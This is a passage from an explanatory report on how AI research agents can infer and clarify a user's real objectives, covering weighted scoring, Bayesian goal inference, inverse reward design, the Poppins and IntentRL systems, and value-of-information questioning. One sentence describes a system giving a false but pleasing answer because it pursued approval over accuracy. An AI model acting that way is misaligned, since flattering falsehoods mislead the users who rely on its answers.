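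None of this research tested whether people who leave out objectives make worse decisions. Leaving out an objective does no harm if including it would not change the choice.

A follow-up paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), tested ways of getting a fuller list. People thought of more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they saw category names, or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Sample objectives helped less. An agent helping someone choose a car could offer headings such as cost, safety and comfort and let the user list objectives under each.

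### Combining several objectives

If the user cares about both cost and emissions, the agent needs a way to combine them. The usual one is to add up weighted scores:

U(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here a is an option, such as car A, and i runs over the objectives. The score vᵢ(a) says how well option a does on objective i, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The weight wᵢ says how much objective i counts, and the weights add up to 1. U(a) is the option's total, and the option with the highest total is the best choice. (The U in the decision problem described earlier also varied with how the facts turn out. This one takes the facts as known.)

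With only two cars, car B scores 1 on cost and car A scores 0. If gallons burned stand in for emissions, car A scores 1 on emissions and car B scores 0. So U(A) is the weight on emissions, and U(B) is the weight on cost. Car A wins if the user would rather avoid burning 429 gallons than save $1,000, which is about $2.33 per gallon avoided. That is on top of the price of the gasoline, which the net cost already includes.

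A user can answer "Would you pay $1,000 more to burn 429 fewer gallons?" Asking "How important are emissions to you, out of ten?" is much less useful, because a weight applies to the whole difference between the worst and best options being compared. Suppose the user is exactly indifferent between the two cars, so both weights are 0.5. The agent then finds an unreliable third car that burns 1,250 gallons and has a net cost of $20,000. The cost scale now runs from $13,000 to $20,000, so car A's cost score rises from 0 to 0.86. If the weights stay at 0.5, car A's total rises to 0.93 while car B's stays at 0.5. Neither the two cars nor the user's preferences have changed, so the agent should have raised the weight on cost to match the wider range.

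Keeney likewise states trade-offs in specific amounts. In one example, he asks whether it is worth spending $30 million to cut the yearly chance of an offshore platform failing from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

### When adding scores is invalid

Adding up points across objectives works only if the value of doing better on one objective doesn't depend on how the option does on the others. Morton gives the example of a house buyer who would use extra space for parties in a cheap house. In an expensive house, the buyer couldn't afford parties, so the extra space would only mean more cleaning. Giving extra space the same number of points in both houses would therefore misstate its value to the buyer.

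Health economists face the same problem when they value treatments that extend life, so they multiply length of life by its quality instead of adding the two. Suppose they added them with equal weights, and 50 years counted as a length score of 1. An extension of zero years in perfect health would score 0.5 and 20 years at a quality of 0.4 would score only 0.4, so the sum would favor a treatment that does nothing.

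Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state that with three or more objectives, an additive function exists if and only if the objectives are mutually preferentially independent. This means that for any division of the objectives into two groups, the person's preferences among levels of one group don't depend on the levels of the other. With only two objectives, the requirement is stricter.

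Even when an additive function exists, an analyst can easily get the scores wrong. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years and a function of how much the person can spend. These preferences meet the condition, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In an additive function, a quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1 if the person would give up equal amounts of something else for each half of the improvement. Starting from 50 years each time, this person would give up 40 to go from 0.2 to about 0.45, and also 40 to go from 0.45 to 1, so the midpoint is about 0.45. An analyst who uses the more natural answer of 0.6, and scores the other objectives in the same way, may rank the options wrongly.

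The costs of a car don't have this problem, because a dollar spent on repairs is as bad as a dollar spent on fuel. For something like comfort, an agent should ask what the user would pay for an improvement. Rating each factor separately out of ten would repeat the analyst's mistake.

Weighted sums also handle constraints badly, because a high enough score on one objective can make up for any failure on another. If the user can't drive a manual, no saving will make a manual car a good choice. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose removing every option that breaks a constraint and scoring only those that remain. If nothing remains, or if the agent can't tell which constraints apply, they suggest the agent ask, say it is unsure, or decline to choose.

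Zhou and colleagues also give a short proof that better weights cannot solve this. Suppose a cheap manual car and a more expensive automatic have fixed scores for cost and comfort. A user who can drive both should buy the manual, but a user who can drive only automatics should buy the automatic. A formula based only on the scores must rank the cars the same way for both users, so it is wrong for one of them whatever the weights. The formula therefore needs to include whether the user can drive a manual. They acknowledge that a single score can work well once it accounts for such facts.

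They argue more broadly that many AI failures in open-ended tasks come from selecting the wrong objectives, not from a lack of ability. For instance, a system might give a false answer that the user likes because it pursued approval where accuracy should have come first. Their position paper has no experiments, so it can't establish how common such failures are compared with ordinary mistakes. It does offer a test for when one score is enough. The score should rank actions much as a human judge would, and its top-ranked action should seldom break a constraint. Both should roughly hold under unusual conditions.

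Treating too much as a constraint can rule out good options, as Zhou and colleagues also recognize. A $15,000 limit might be all the money the user has, or a guess at what a decent used car costs. If it is a guess, a strict filter would keep the user from hearing about a $15,400 car that saves $2,000 over the next few years.

### The same priority measured in different ways

An agent can identify the right objective and still choose a criterion that the user would not have chosen. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, tested what agents do when the user names a priority without saying how to measure it. They asked two agents, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the other Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. One version of the prompt added a sentence asking for special attention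 to long-term growth potential, another added a sentence asking for attention to long-term business resilience, and a neutral version added nothing. Each agent ran each version six times, for 36 runs in all.

The two researchers labeled the reports without seeing which agent or prompt had produced them. Of the 24 reports whose prompts stated a priority, 21 focused on it, so the agents did well on this simple test of following instructions. The other three, all from growth prompts, gave growth and resilience equal attention, as did all 12 neutral reports.

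Their criteria were another matter. Six of the 12 growth reports named a company with stronger growth prospects:

| Agent | Reports naming a company | Company | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | Microsoft | Growth after allowing for risk or predictability |
| Anthropic | 2 | Alphabet | How fast the company was growing |

One of the OpenAI agent's reports credited Microsoft with "the superior risk-adjusted long-term growth profile", while one of the Anthropic agent's reports said that Alphabet's growth rate "may remain structurally higher over the next five years". Both statements can be true, and the agents broadly agreed about the companies. Every report from the OpenAI agent said that Alphabet had more upside, and one of the Anthropic agent's growth reports said that Microsoft offered more protection against losses. The agents reached opposite answers because they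 measured growth differently. A user who asked for "growth" would have received an answer based on one measure or the other without having chosen which.

The same problem can stay hidden when reports agree, as they did on resilience. Nine of the 12 resilience reports named a more resilient company, and all nine chose Microsoft. The six from the OpenAI agent pointed out that Microsoft depends less on advertising, which tends to shrink in recessions. The three from the Anthropic agent relied on Microsoft's top credit ratings, which measure how likely a company is to repay its debts. With another pair of companies, these criteria could easily favor different choices, and a user worried about recessions might get a recommendation based on credit ratings.

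Checking the agents' research might not have revealed which criterion they were using. The OpenAI agent's search terms overlapped by 43% on average between runs, whether or not the runs had the same prompt, and 94% of its citations went to nine documents that it cited under all three prompts. The Anthropic agent changed its search terms when the priority changed, but the sources it cited did not detectably differ. The OpenAI agent's behavior resembles a result from Wen and colleagues, who removed preferences from research questions and found little change in where the search terms came from.

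No agent asked what the priority meant. But the researchers submitted the runs in batches with nobody available to reply, so this is weak evidence about what the agents would do in a live conversation.

The study is also limited to one comparison on one day, and the disagreement about growth rests on six reports. The researchers chose which criteria to track after looking at the data, and their statistical tests did not cover this disagreement. The agents also differed in more than their models. The OpenAI agent used medium reasoning effort and opened company filings to search within them, while the Anthropic agent used high effort and wrote from search results without opening a page. Sharma and Suchdev therefore don't attribute the difference to the models. They also didn't ask any users what they would have meant by growth, so neither answer counts as a mistake.

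Even one such split, though, is a good reason for an agent to spell out the criterion when it writes down an objective. "Prefer the company with the higher expected revenue growth over five years" and "prefer the company more likely to grow by at least 10% a year" are both reasonable readings of "growth", and a user who sees either one can tell whether it is what they meant. Sharma and Suchdev suggest letting users see and change the proposed criteria before the research begins.

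## Inferring the objective from wording and context

A research agent can often make a good guess at the user's objective without asking. People who want different things tend to word their questions differently, and the rest of the conversation may hold more clues. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, combines the two:

P(objective | question, context) ∝ P(question | objective, context) × P(objective | context)

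The last term is the prior, which is how likely the objective is before the agent considers the wording of the question. The term before it is the likelihood, which is the chance that someone with that objective would ask this question. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent multiplies the two terms for each objective it is considering, then scales the products so that they add up to 1. The scaled products are the posterior probabilities.

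Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of people looking for a used car under $15,000 mainly want to save money, and 20% mainly want to reduce emissions. Suppose also that 35% of the people who want to save money would ask for a "fuel-efficient" car, compared with 60% of those who want to reduce emissions. The others would ask for something "cheap to run" or "green".

| Objective | Prior | Chance of saying "fuel-efficient" | Product | Posterior |
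|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend less | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| Emit less | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.3 |

The word "fuel-efficient" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3 that the buyer's objective is to reduce emissions, but cost is still the better guess because many more buyers care about it to begin with.

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. If both kinds of user were equally likely to say "fuel-efficient", the agent would learn nothing from the word. This may often happen when people fit their questions to what they think a system can provide, as Taylor's library patrons did.

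Context changes the prior. If the user mentioned earlier that commuting takes up too much of their pay, the agent might raise the prior for cost to 0.95, and the posterior would then be 0.92. Stored notes from past conversations can also inform the prior, although an agent can misapply them.

The agent can only use the formula to compare objectives it has thought of. If it never considers that the user might value fuel economy for its own sake, that objective has a probability of zero, however the user words the question.

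### When the likeliest objective is the wrong one to act on

The choice of car should take into account how much harm a wrong guess would do, as well as the 70% chance that the user wants to save money. That probability alone favors car B, which had the lower net cost in the earlier comparison.

The loss from a recommendation is how much worse it is for the user than the best option. Car A costs $1,000 more than car B overall, so recommending car A to a cost-minded user results in a loss of $1,000. Suppose an emissions-minded user would consider getting car B instead of car A as bad as losing $3,000. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

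| Recommendation | Loss if the user wants to spend less (0.7) | Loss if the user wants to emit less (0.3) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | $1,000 | $0 | $700 |
| Car B | $0 | $3,000 | $900 |

So the agent should recommend car A, even though the user probably cares more about cost. If p is the probability that the user cares more about cost, the two expected losses are equal when 1,000p = 3,000(1 − p), which gives p = 0.75. Car B is the better choice when p is higher than that, so the remark about commuting, which raised p to 0.92, would change the recommendation to car B.

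The best choice may also be a car that neither kind of user would pick. Suppose a third car would lose a cost-minded user $400 and an emissions-minded user the equivalent of $900. Its expected loss is $550, lower than for either of the other two cars.

The $3,000 is the weakest number here. It puts a dollar value on something the user may never have thought of in dollars, and the agent has to compare it with a loss to a different hypothetical user. But the agent doesn't need the exact figure, because at these probabilities car A is the better choice if the loss is more than about $2,333.

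A report can also recommend car B for saving money and car A for reducing emissions. The agent can then put the recommendation with the lower expected loss first, for readers who read no further. Asking the user which goal matters more might avoid the loss altogether, if the answer is worth the interruption.

### Working out why someone would ask

The likelihoods in the car example were guesses. Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, derive such likelihoods from a theory of how people choose what to ask. Their model covers yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you have iced tea?" in a bar that serves only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay.

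The model in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* begins with an imaginary literal answerer, who gives only a truthful "yes" or "no". The questioner tends to choose the question whose literal answer would most help them make a decision. A customer who asks for iced tea therefore probably wants iced tea, because someone who wanted iced coffee would do better to ask for that.

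A cooperative answerer reverses this reasoning using Bayes' rule, with the questioner's decision problem in place of the objective:

P(decision problem | question) ∝ P(question | decision problem) × P(decision problem)

The answerer then uses those probabilities to estimate how useful each reply would be, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the reply with the highest score. The model's score also includes some credit for how much a reply narrows down the facts, whether or not the questioner needs them.

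Linglib, a library that formalizes models from linguistics, includes a simplified version. It makes the customer five times as likely to want iced tea as any one of the other drinks. To score each reply, it uses people's ratings of how well one item would do for someone who wanted another, on a scale from 0 to 10. For someone who wants iced tea, iced coffee scores 5.7, soda 3.6 and Chardonnay 2.4. Leaving with nothing scores 3.4. Each drink the bartender mentions costs about one point. The table compares the results with the full model's predictions and with what people said, both averaged over 30 similar situations. (The scores leave out the small credit for narrowing down the facts, which doesn't change their order.)

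| Reply | Expected usefulness | After cost | Full model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, but we have iced coffee" | 5.56 | 4.56 | 62% | 52% |
| "No" | 3.40 | 3.40 | 22% | 20% |
| "No, but we have soda" | 4.24 | 3.24 | 14% | 18% |
| Lists all three drinks | 7.13 | 4.13 | under 1% | 10% |
| "No, but we have Chardonnay" | 3.31 | 2.31 | under 1% | 0% |

A full list is the most useful reply because it helps no matter what the customer wants, but its length is a disadvantage. The simplified version of the model still ranks the full list second, while the full model almost never predicts it.

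The researchers tuned the full model to people's replies, so its close match to those replies is less impressive than it looks. The weight on usefulness to the questioner also fell from 96% in the iced tea study, where the rest was on narrowing down the facts, to 29% in a later study.

The human experiments are better evidence that people take goals into account. For the iced tea study, *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* recruited 162 people online, who read short scenarios and typed their own replies. A second experiment, with 130 recruits, kept the question and the available items the same but changed the reason for asking. Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins give an example in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*. A friend asks, "Do you have a blanket?" because they are either having guests to sleep over or packing a large mirror. You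 have a sleeping bag, bubble wrap, a pillow and a carpet. People tended to mention the item that suited the situation, such as the sleeping bag for the guests and the bubble wrap for the mirror.

*Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* describes an older experiment by Clark in which callers asked liquor stores whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. If the caller first said, "I want to buy some bourbon", staff were more likely to give the actual price. If the caller said, "I've got $5 to spend", they were more likely to answer just yes or no, which was all the caller needed to know.

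People also mention goals when they explain such replies. When 50 participants were asked to explain why an answerer had offered a particular alternative, they referred to what the questioner wanted in 43% of their explanations and to features that mattered for that purpose in another 20%. They said that the items were similar in general in only 21%.

None of this tests the harder case in the car question. The customer who asks for iced tea does want iced tea, so the answerer only has to find a substitute. The model also assumes that people choose questions that suit their decisions. A car buyer who wrongly believes the most fuel-efficient car must be the cheapest to own chooses a poor question, but an estimate of the 35% has to include such buyers. An agent therefore needs to consider users' mistaken beliefs as well as what they want.

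### Testing language models on the same questions

Early language models did poorly on these questions without help. In the experiment that varied the reason for asking, GPT-3 listed every available item in 42% of its replies, compared with 3% for people. After it saw one worked example, it picked the item best suited to the situation in 54% of replies, compared with 33% for people. Explaining the reasoning without giving an example answer helped much less, and GPT-3 still listed everything in 39% of replies. GPT-3 is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but an agent can still easily avoid working out what the user wants by listing everything.

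More recent work uses a language model to supply parts of the calculation. Hawkins and colleagues needed hundreds of people to rate how well one item would replace another. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GPT-4o mini instead, and its ratings closely matched the human ones (R² of 0.92 and 0.87 in the two experiments, where 1 is a perfect match).

*Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components* then had GPT-4o mini do more of the work. In one of the two versions that best matched human replies, the model listed goals the questioner might have and estimated how likely someone with each goal would be to ask the question. A program then combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. A single prompt describing the same reasoning produced replies that matched human replies less well.

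A research agent could estimate its own likelihoods in this way, by listing several objectives and considering how likely a user with each one would be to ask for "the most fuel-efficient used car" and what else they might have said. But it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from reasoning about goals. The results changed only slightly when the researchers removed the goal from the prompt that estimated how likely the question was. Splitting the task into steps also gave the model more computation, which may itself have helped.

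GPT-4o mini proposed plausible goals, but they stayed close to the item in the question. People who did the same task suggested more varied goals, often about the social situation. The model's narrower range could be a serious weakness in an agent trying to spot a misdirected question, because a list of variations on "wants a fuel-efficient car" would leave out the objective the agent needs to find.

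### Treating a written objective as evidence

A user who states an objective may still have stated the wrong one. Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem with reward functions, the rules that assign points to each outcome of a robot's actions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it.

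In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she never thinks about lava. If the robot later comes across lava and follows her reward function literally, it may drive straight in.

The method assumes that Alice's reward function worked well in the places she had in mind. Formally, the chance that she would write a particular reward function is

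P(written reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true score)

The expected true score is how well the robot would satisfy Alice's real preferences if it followed the written reward in the training environment. The number β reflects how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing reward functions. If β is zero, the robot learns nothing from her choice, and if β is large, she almost always picks a reward function that leads to good behavior.

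The robot can then use Bayes' rule to estimate which true reward Alice had in mind. The training environment has no lava, so a reward function that penalizes lava would lead to the same behavior there as one that ignores it. What Alice wrote is equally good evidence for both, so the robot can be fairly sure of her views on grass but remains uncertain about lava.

The same reasoning applies to the car question. Suppose the user was picturing ordinary gasoline cars with similar prices, repair bills and resale values. The most fuel-efficient of these is also the cheapest to own and has the lowest emissions, so the agent can rely on the user's criterion whether the user wants to save money or reduce emissions. But an expensive hybrid that loses its value quickly can use less fuel and still cost more to own, and the agent can't tell from the user's wording whether cost or fuel economy matters.

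It also applies to objectives the agent writes and the user accepts. A user might agree to "lowest net cost over 50,000 miles" while assuming that every car on the list will be reasonably safe. If the cheapest car has a terrible crash rating, the user's agreement isn't evidence that they would accept that car.

#### Choosing cautiously

Once the robot has a range of possible reward functions, it could maximize the average score across them, much as the expected-loss calculation did for the two cars. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as following a single average reward function, so the robot takes no extra care where the possibilities disagree. Their robot instead chooses the route whose worst score across a sample of possible reward functions is highest.

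The method was tested in a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used the method drove into lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed gave conflicting readings, with one classifying lava as the target and the other classifying it as grass. The robot headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

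The improvement was smaller in a harder version, where the robot had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target before scoring it. Some lava squares then looked like targets, which misled the robot under every method. The researchers also chose the faulty reward functions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what mistakes people make when they write down what they want. They list human studies as future work.

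Choosing by the worst case can be far too cautious. Car A's worst outcome is a $1,000 loss for a user who cares about cost, while car B's is a loss equivalent to $3,000 for a user who cares about emissions. The rule therefore picks car A even if the agent is 99% sure that the user cares about cost. At that probability, car A's expected loss is $990 and car B's is $30. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar, because it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

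The result also depends on the baseline the agent uses. If it scores each car by how much better or worse it is than car B, car B always scores zero, while car A scores −$1,000 or +$3,000. Car B now has the better worst case, although nothing about the cars or the user has changed. The expected-loss method doesn't have this problem, because car A is still $200 better on average.

For most research questions, expected loss is therefore a better default. The worst case deserves more attention when a possible mistake would be very harmful or impossible to undo.

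Like any use of Bayes' rule, inverse reward design can't recover an objective that is missing from the list of possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### Inferring an objective from the user's screen

People's actions can also reveal what they want. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) describes a Bayesian model that infers goals from both actions and instructions. Its inferences closely matched those of people who had seen the same actions and instructions. A version that used only the actions matched them less well.

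Lam, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Objectives*, built a system that starts with the user's screen instead of a question. Their browser extension, Poppins, works in four steps:

1. **Observe.** The user clicks a button, and the extension captures the visible window and the text of the page.
2. **Induce an objective.** A model that can read images considers what kind of work this is, how far along it is, who it is for and what the finished result should look like. It then writes several possible objectives, each with a name, a short description and a weight from 1 to 10 for its importance.
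3. **Generate candidates.** The system adds the objective with the highest weight to its prompt and produces several possible outputs, such as ideas for a software tool.
4. **Rank them.** Another model scores the candidates against the same objective and keeps the best.

In the paper's running example, a researcher is editing a paper's system description. Poppins proposes the objectives "Enhance technical clarity" (weight 9) and "Strengthen evaluation presentation" (weight 8), and proceeds with the first. The user can choose another objective or edit the wording. The process takes one to three minutes.

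An objective's weight estimates how important it is, not how likely it is to be right. By default, the system acts only on the objective with the highest weight. It does not calculate probabilities or losses.

Lam and colleagues tested the objectives on two groups. In the smaller study, 14 people captured their browser screens over three days, and a script selected five varied screens from each person. In the larger study, 205 people each uploaded two screenshots of moments when they might have wanted help from AI. Both groups rated the top objective for accuracy and usefulness on a scale from −3 to 3. They also compared outputs from the same model, given the same screenshot and prompt, with and without an objective. The win rate is how often they preferred the output with an objective, so 50% would mean no overall preference.

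| | 14 participants | 205 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 70 | 410 |
| Average accuracy rating | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Rated "accurate" or "very accurate" | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Average usefulness rating | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| Rated "useful" or "very useful" | 75.0% | 79.8% |
| Win rate for suggested experts | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Win rate for tool designs | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Win rate for feedback | 71.4% | 66.1% |

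One participant's screen showed a handbook for teaching assistants (TAs), with an unresolved comment about clarifying the TA role. The induced objective was "Enhance TA role description", and the resulting feedback included suggested examples to add to that description. Without an objective, the model gave feedback on teaching strategies, which was relevant to the handbook but not to clarifying the role.

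The smaller study isolates inference better. In the larger one, participants first picked their most important goal from the top three objectives or wrote their own, and the system worked from that goal. The other version did not receive this information, so part of its disadvantage may come from the user's choice rather than the system's guess.

Participants picked the objective with the highest weight 42.9% of the time, the second 29.5% and the third 25.4%, so the weights were only a little better than a random choice among the three. A user can have all three goals at once, so the two a participant didn't pick weren't necessarily wrong. But a system that acted only on its top objective would have missed the user's priority more than half the time.

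Ranking also helped, though less clearly. In both studies, participants preferred the best of a larger pool of candidates to the best of a smaller pool about 60% of the time. Lam and colleagues did not ask participants to compare these outputs with ones chosen by a judge that hadn't seen the objective, so some of the gain may come simply from having more candidates.

Seventeen people, including the 14 above, also tried Poppins for an hour on their own writing. They compared a standard chat tool with a version of Poppins that gives feedback from simulated experts, then tried another version that builds small software tools.

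| Share of participants who rated it | Chat tool | Poppins experts | Poppins tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Useful" or "very useful" | 64.7% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Good" or "very good" quality | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |

The expert version's advantage in overall quality was statistically significant, but its advantages in usefulness, relevance and user control were not. The tool-building version was no more useful than ordinary chat and slightly worse in quality, even though 82.4% of participants rated the objectives it inferred as relevant or very relevant. Many of them just wanted written feedback, so an agent can infer the right objective and still respond in the wrong form.

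### What accuracy ratings can show

If a user rates an induced objective as accurate, it is probably not badly wrong. The ratings in the larger study are useful for this limited check because they cover many kinds of work and the raters knew their own tasks. Participants rated about a quarter of the objectives below "accurate", even though they had chosen the screenshots themselves and may have picked tasks that were easy to recognize.

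The ratings are much weaker evidence that the system found what the user most wanted. Lam and colleagues noticed in the hour-long sessions that people were "quick to confirm goals" unless something was clearly wrong. In the larger study, participants chose a suggested objective instead of writing their own 97.8% of the time. The researchers warn against treating this as an accuracy rate, since picking from a list takes less effort than writing.

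People may also adopt a goal because the system suggested it. One participant began without any goals and said of a suggestion, "It actually is something that I need, but I just didn't know". The system may have uncovered a real need, since Bond and colleagues found that people often recognize important objectives they had failed to list. But someone talked into a new goal would probably say much the same thing, and a rating given after the suggestion doesn't show which of the two happened.

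Vague objectives are also easy to agree with. Few people would reject "Enhance technical clarity" for a research paper. A cost-minded user and an emissions-minded user could both rate "find an economical used car" as very accurate, so their approval wouldn't help the agent choose between car A and car B. The agent would learn more from their reaction to "find the car that costs least overall, even if it burns more fuel", which only the cost-minded user would accept.

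## Asking the user about the objective

When wording and context leave the objective in doubt, an agent can ask the user. But questions take up the user's time, so the agent should ask only if the answer is likely to prevent more loss than the interruption causes. Van Rooy applied this idea, known as the value of information, to questions, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966).

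### When a question is worth the interruption

In the car example, the agent assigns a 70% probability that the user mainly wants to save money and 30% that they mainly want to reduce emissions. If it must choose between the two cars without asking, it should recommend car A, which has an expected loss of $700.

Now suppose it asks which goal matters more and always gets a correct answer. It recommends car B to users who want to save money and car A to the others, so nobody loses anything. The question is worth $700 − $0 = $700.

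Answers are rarely that reliable, because users can misread a question and agents can misread a reply. Suppose the agent correctly identifies the user's objective nine times in ten, whatever that objective is.

| What goes wrong | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants to spend less, but the agent recommends car A | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | $1,000 | $70 |
| The user wants to emit less, but the agent recommends car B | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | $3,000 | $90 |

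The expected loss after asking is $70 + $90 = $160, so the question is worth $700 − $160 = $540. If the agent got the objective right only 56% of the time, the question would be worth nothing, because the agent could do just as well by ignoring the answer and recommending car A.

The value of asking also depends on what the agent already knows. After the user's remark about commuting, there was a 92% chance that they cared more about cost. The agent's best choice was then car B, with an expected loss of $240, so even a perfect answer would be worth only $240. That is still far more than the 50 cents that a one-minute question costs someone who values their time at $30 an hour.

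*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible answers and calculates how much they would improve its final choice on average. It subtracts a fixed penalty per question, asks the question with the highest net value, and stops when no question's net value is positive.

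Many agents instead ask questions until they are confident enough about what the user wants. That rule ignores how much the answers matter to the decision. An agent choosing between two cars may not know which color the user prefers, but it has no reason to ask if both cars come in every color. Dong and colleagues tested their procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. But it considers only one question at a time, so it would skip a question that becomes useful only after a second one is asked.

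The calculation so far assumes that the user can't change the agent's choice. Often the user can correct it, which makes asking less valuable. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, an agent that compares the value of asking with the value of acting now and perhaps being corrected, and asks only if asking has the higher value.

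Suppose an agent acts on the more likely objective and has a 30% chance of being wrong. In a chat, replying to a clarifying question might take the user one minute, and correcting a bad answer might also take one minute. Asking therefore takes a minute every time, while acting loses 0.3 minutes on average, so the agent should just answer. If a mistake means another 30-minute research run, acting loses nine minutes on average and the agent should ask. The agent has even more reason to ask if the user might not notice the mistake. For example, a user who asked about fuel economy might accept a report on fuel economy even if it doesn't serve their actual objective.

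REVOIR behaved much like this in tests with a simulated user. When the user could easily correct its answers, it often found that a question would add nothing. In a household planning test that required learning the user's preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of them. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason harder, which is a concern for research agents that run at high effort.

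Recommending a different car for each objective would make the question unnecessary, but this becomes impractical when each possible objective needs its own searches.

### How IntentRL learns what to ask

An agent that can judge what a question is worth still has to think of good ones. IntentRL, which Luo and colleagues released in February 2026, trains a small model to ask the user questions before a research run starts. Another model then summarizes the conversation as a more detailed query and passes it to an ordinary research agent.

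Training requires conversations in which someone knows what the user really wants. Luo and colleagues built these from 50 of the roughly 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, which come with detailed queries and grading rubrics. They gave each imaginary user two kinds of hidden requirement.

*Shallow intents* are details that a language model removes from the original query to make it vaguer. The model keeps them as things the user wants but hasn't said. For example, one task asked for the income and finances of nine social strata in China, with a focus on the middle class. The vaguer version asked only for the "economic situation" of the nine strata.

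The model derives *deep intents* by identifying rubric requirements that are missing from the original query and that a search alone could not satisfy, because they depend on the angle the user prefers. For example, a user might want a report to describe each company separately or to compare their strategies.

The next step arranges questions about these intents in a *clarification graph*. Each point in the graph is a multiple-choice question, and each answer leads to the questions it makes relevant, so the agent doesn't ask about details before it knows whether they matter. In one example about companies' work on AI, one of the first questions is whether the user cares about the companies' external activities or their internal strategy. If the user chooses internal strategy, the agent may then ask about strategic direction versus staff development. It asks about hiring versus training only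 if the user chooses staff development.

Different routes through a graph represent users with different preferences. The 50 graphs produced 371 routes, which a language model turned into conversations with 2,347 turns in total.

#### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the model learns from these finished conversations. At each turn, it sees the conversation so far and drafts several next questions. Training makes it more likely to produce the ones that score above the group's average. A question scores well if it resembles one of the intents the graph makes available at that point.

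A model trained only on ideal conversations can make mistakes when its own questions lead to situations unlike those in its training data. After the first stage, the model tended to drift off topic in later turns and repeat questions the user had already dismissed. So the second stage adds conversations between this model and a simulated user who knows the hidden intents, rejects repetitive or irrelevant questions, and answers the rest. Luo and colleagues then train a fresh copy of the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, on both the original and the new conversations.

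The reward for each question is

2 × content + format, if there is no penalty

−2 × penalty + format, if there is one

The content score measures how closely the question resembles the nearest target intent, with a maximum of 1. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two questions in one message and 0 for more than two. Only the second stage penalizes questions that repeat earlier ones, stray from the user's intents or merely restate the original query.

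A single question with a content score of 0.8 therefore earns 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6. The repetition penalty is twice the number of repeats so far, including the current one, so the first repeated question earns −2 × 2 + 1 = −3 and the second earns −2 × 4 + 1 = −7. The penalty for irrelevant questions counts only earlier ones, so as the formula stands, the first irrelevant question is not penalized.

Without the penalties, the model did just as well on the finished conversations, but when it talked to the simulated user, the share of its questions that matched a hidden intent fell from 36% to 13%.

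#### Results against built-in clarifiers

Luo and colleagues tested IntentRL on the 50 DeepResearch Bench tasks they had not used for training. They compared it with the clarifying step in Qwen's research product, a clarifying step for OpenAI's research agent, and models from earlier research.

| Clarifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9.25% | 6.03% |
| OpenAI | 11.32% | 6.96% |
| Tell Me More | 5.19% | 5.62% |
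| Learn-to-Ask | 21.11% | 18.45% |
| IntentRL | 36.44% | 27.49% |

The paper appears to have swapped the definitions of precision and recall by mistake. It defines precision as the share of the user's intents that the questions cover, and recall as the share of questions that match an intent. When the number of turns rose from three to nine, precision fell from 43.33% to 36.44% and recall rose from 14.24% to 27.49%. Asking more questions cannot reduce the share of intents covered, so these figures make sense only under the usual definitions. Under those definitions, about a third of IntentRL's questions matched something the user wanted, and the questions covered about a quarter of the hidden intents. OpenAI's clarifier covered 7% and Qwen's 6%.

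The OpenAI clarifier in this test was GPT-4.1 with a prompt from OpenAI's developer documentation, so we can infer little from its score about the questions ChatGPT asks today.

IntentRL also improved the final reports. The table gives their overall scores on DeepResearch Bench.

| Research agent | No questions | Built-in clarifier | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.39 | 40.72 | 43.65 |
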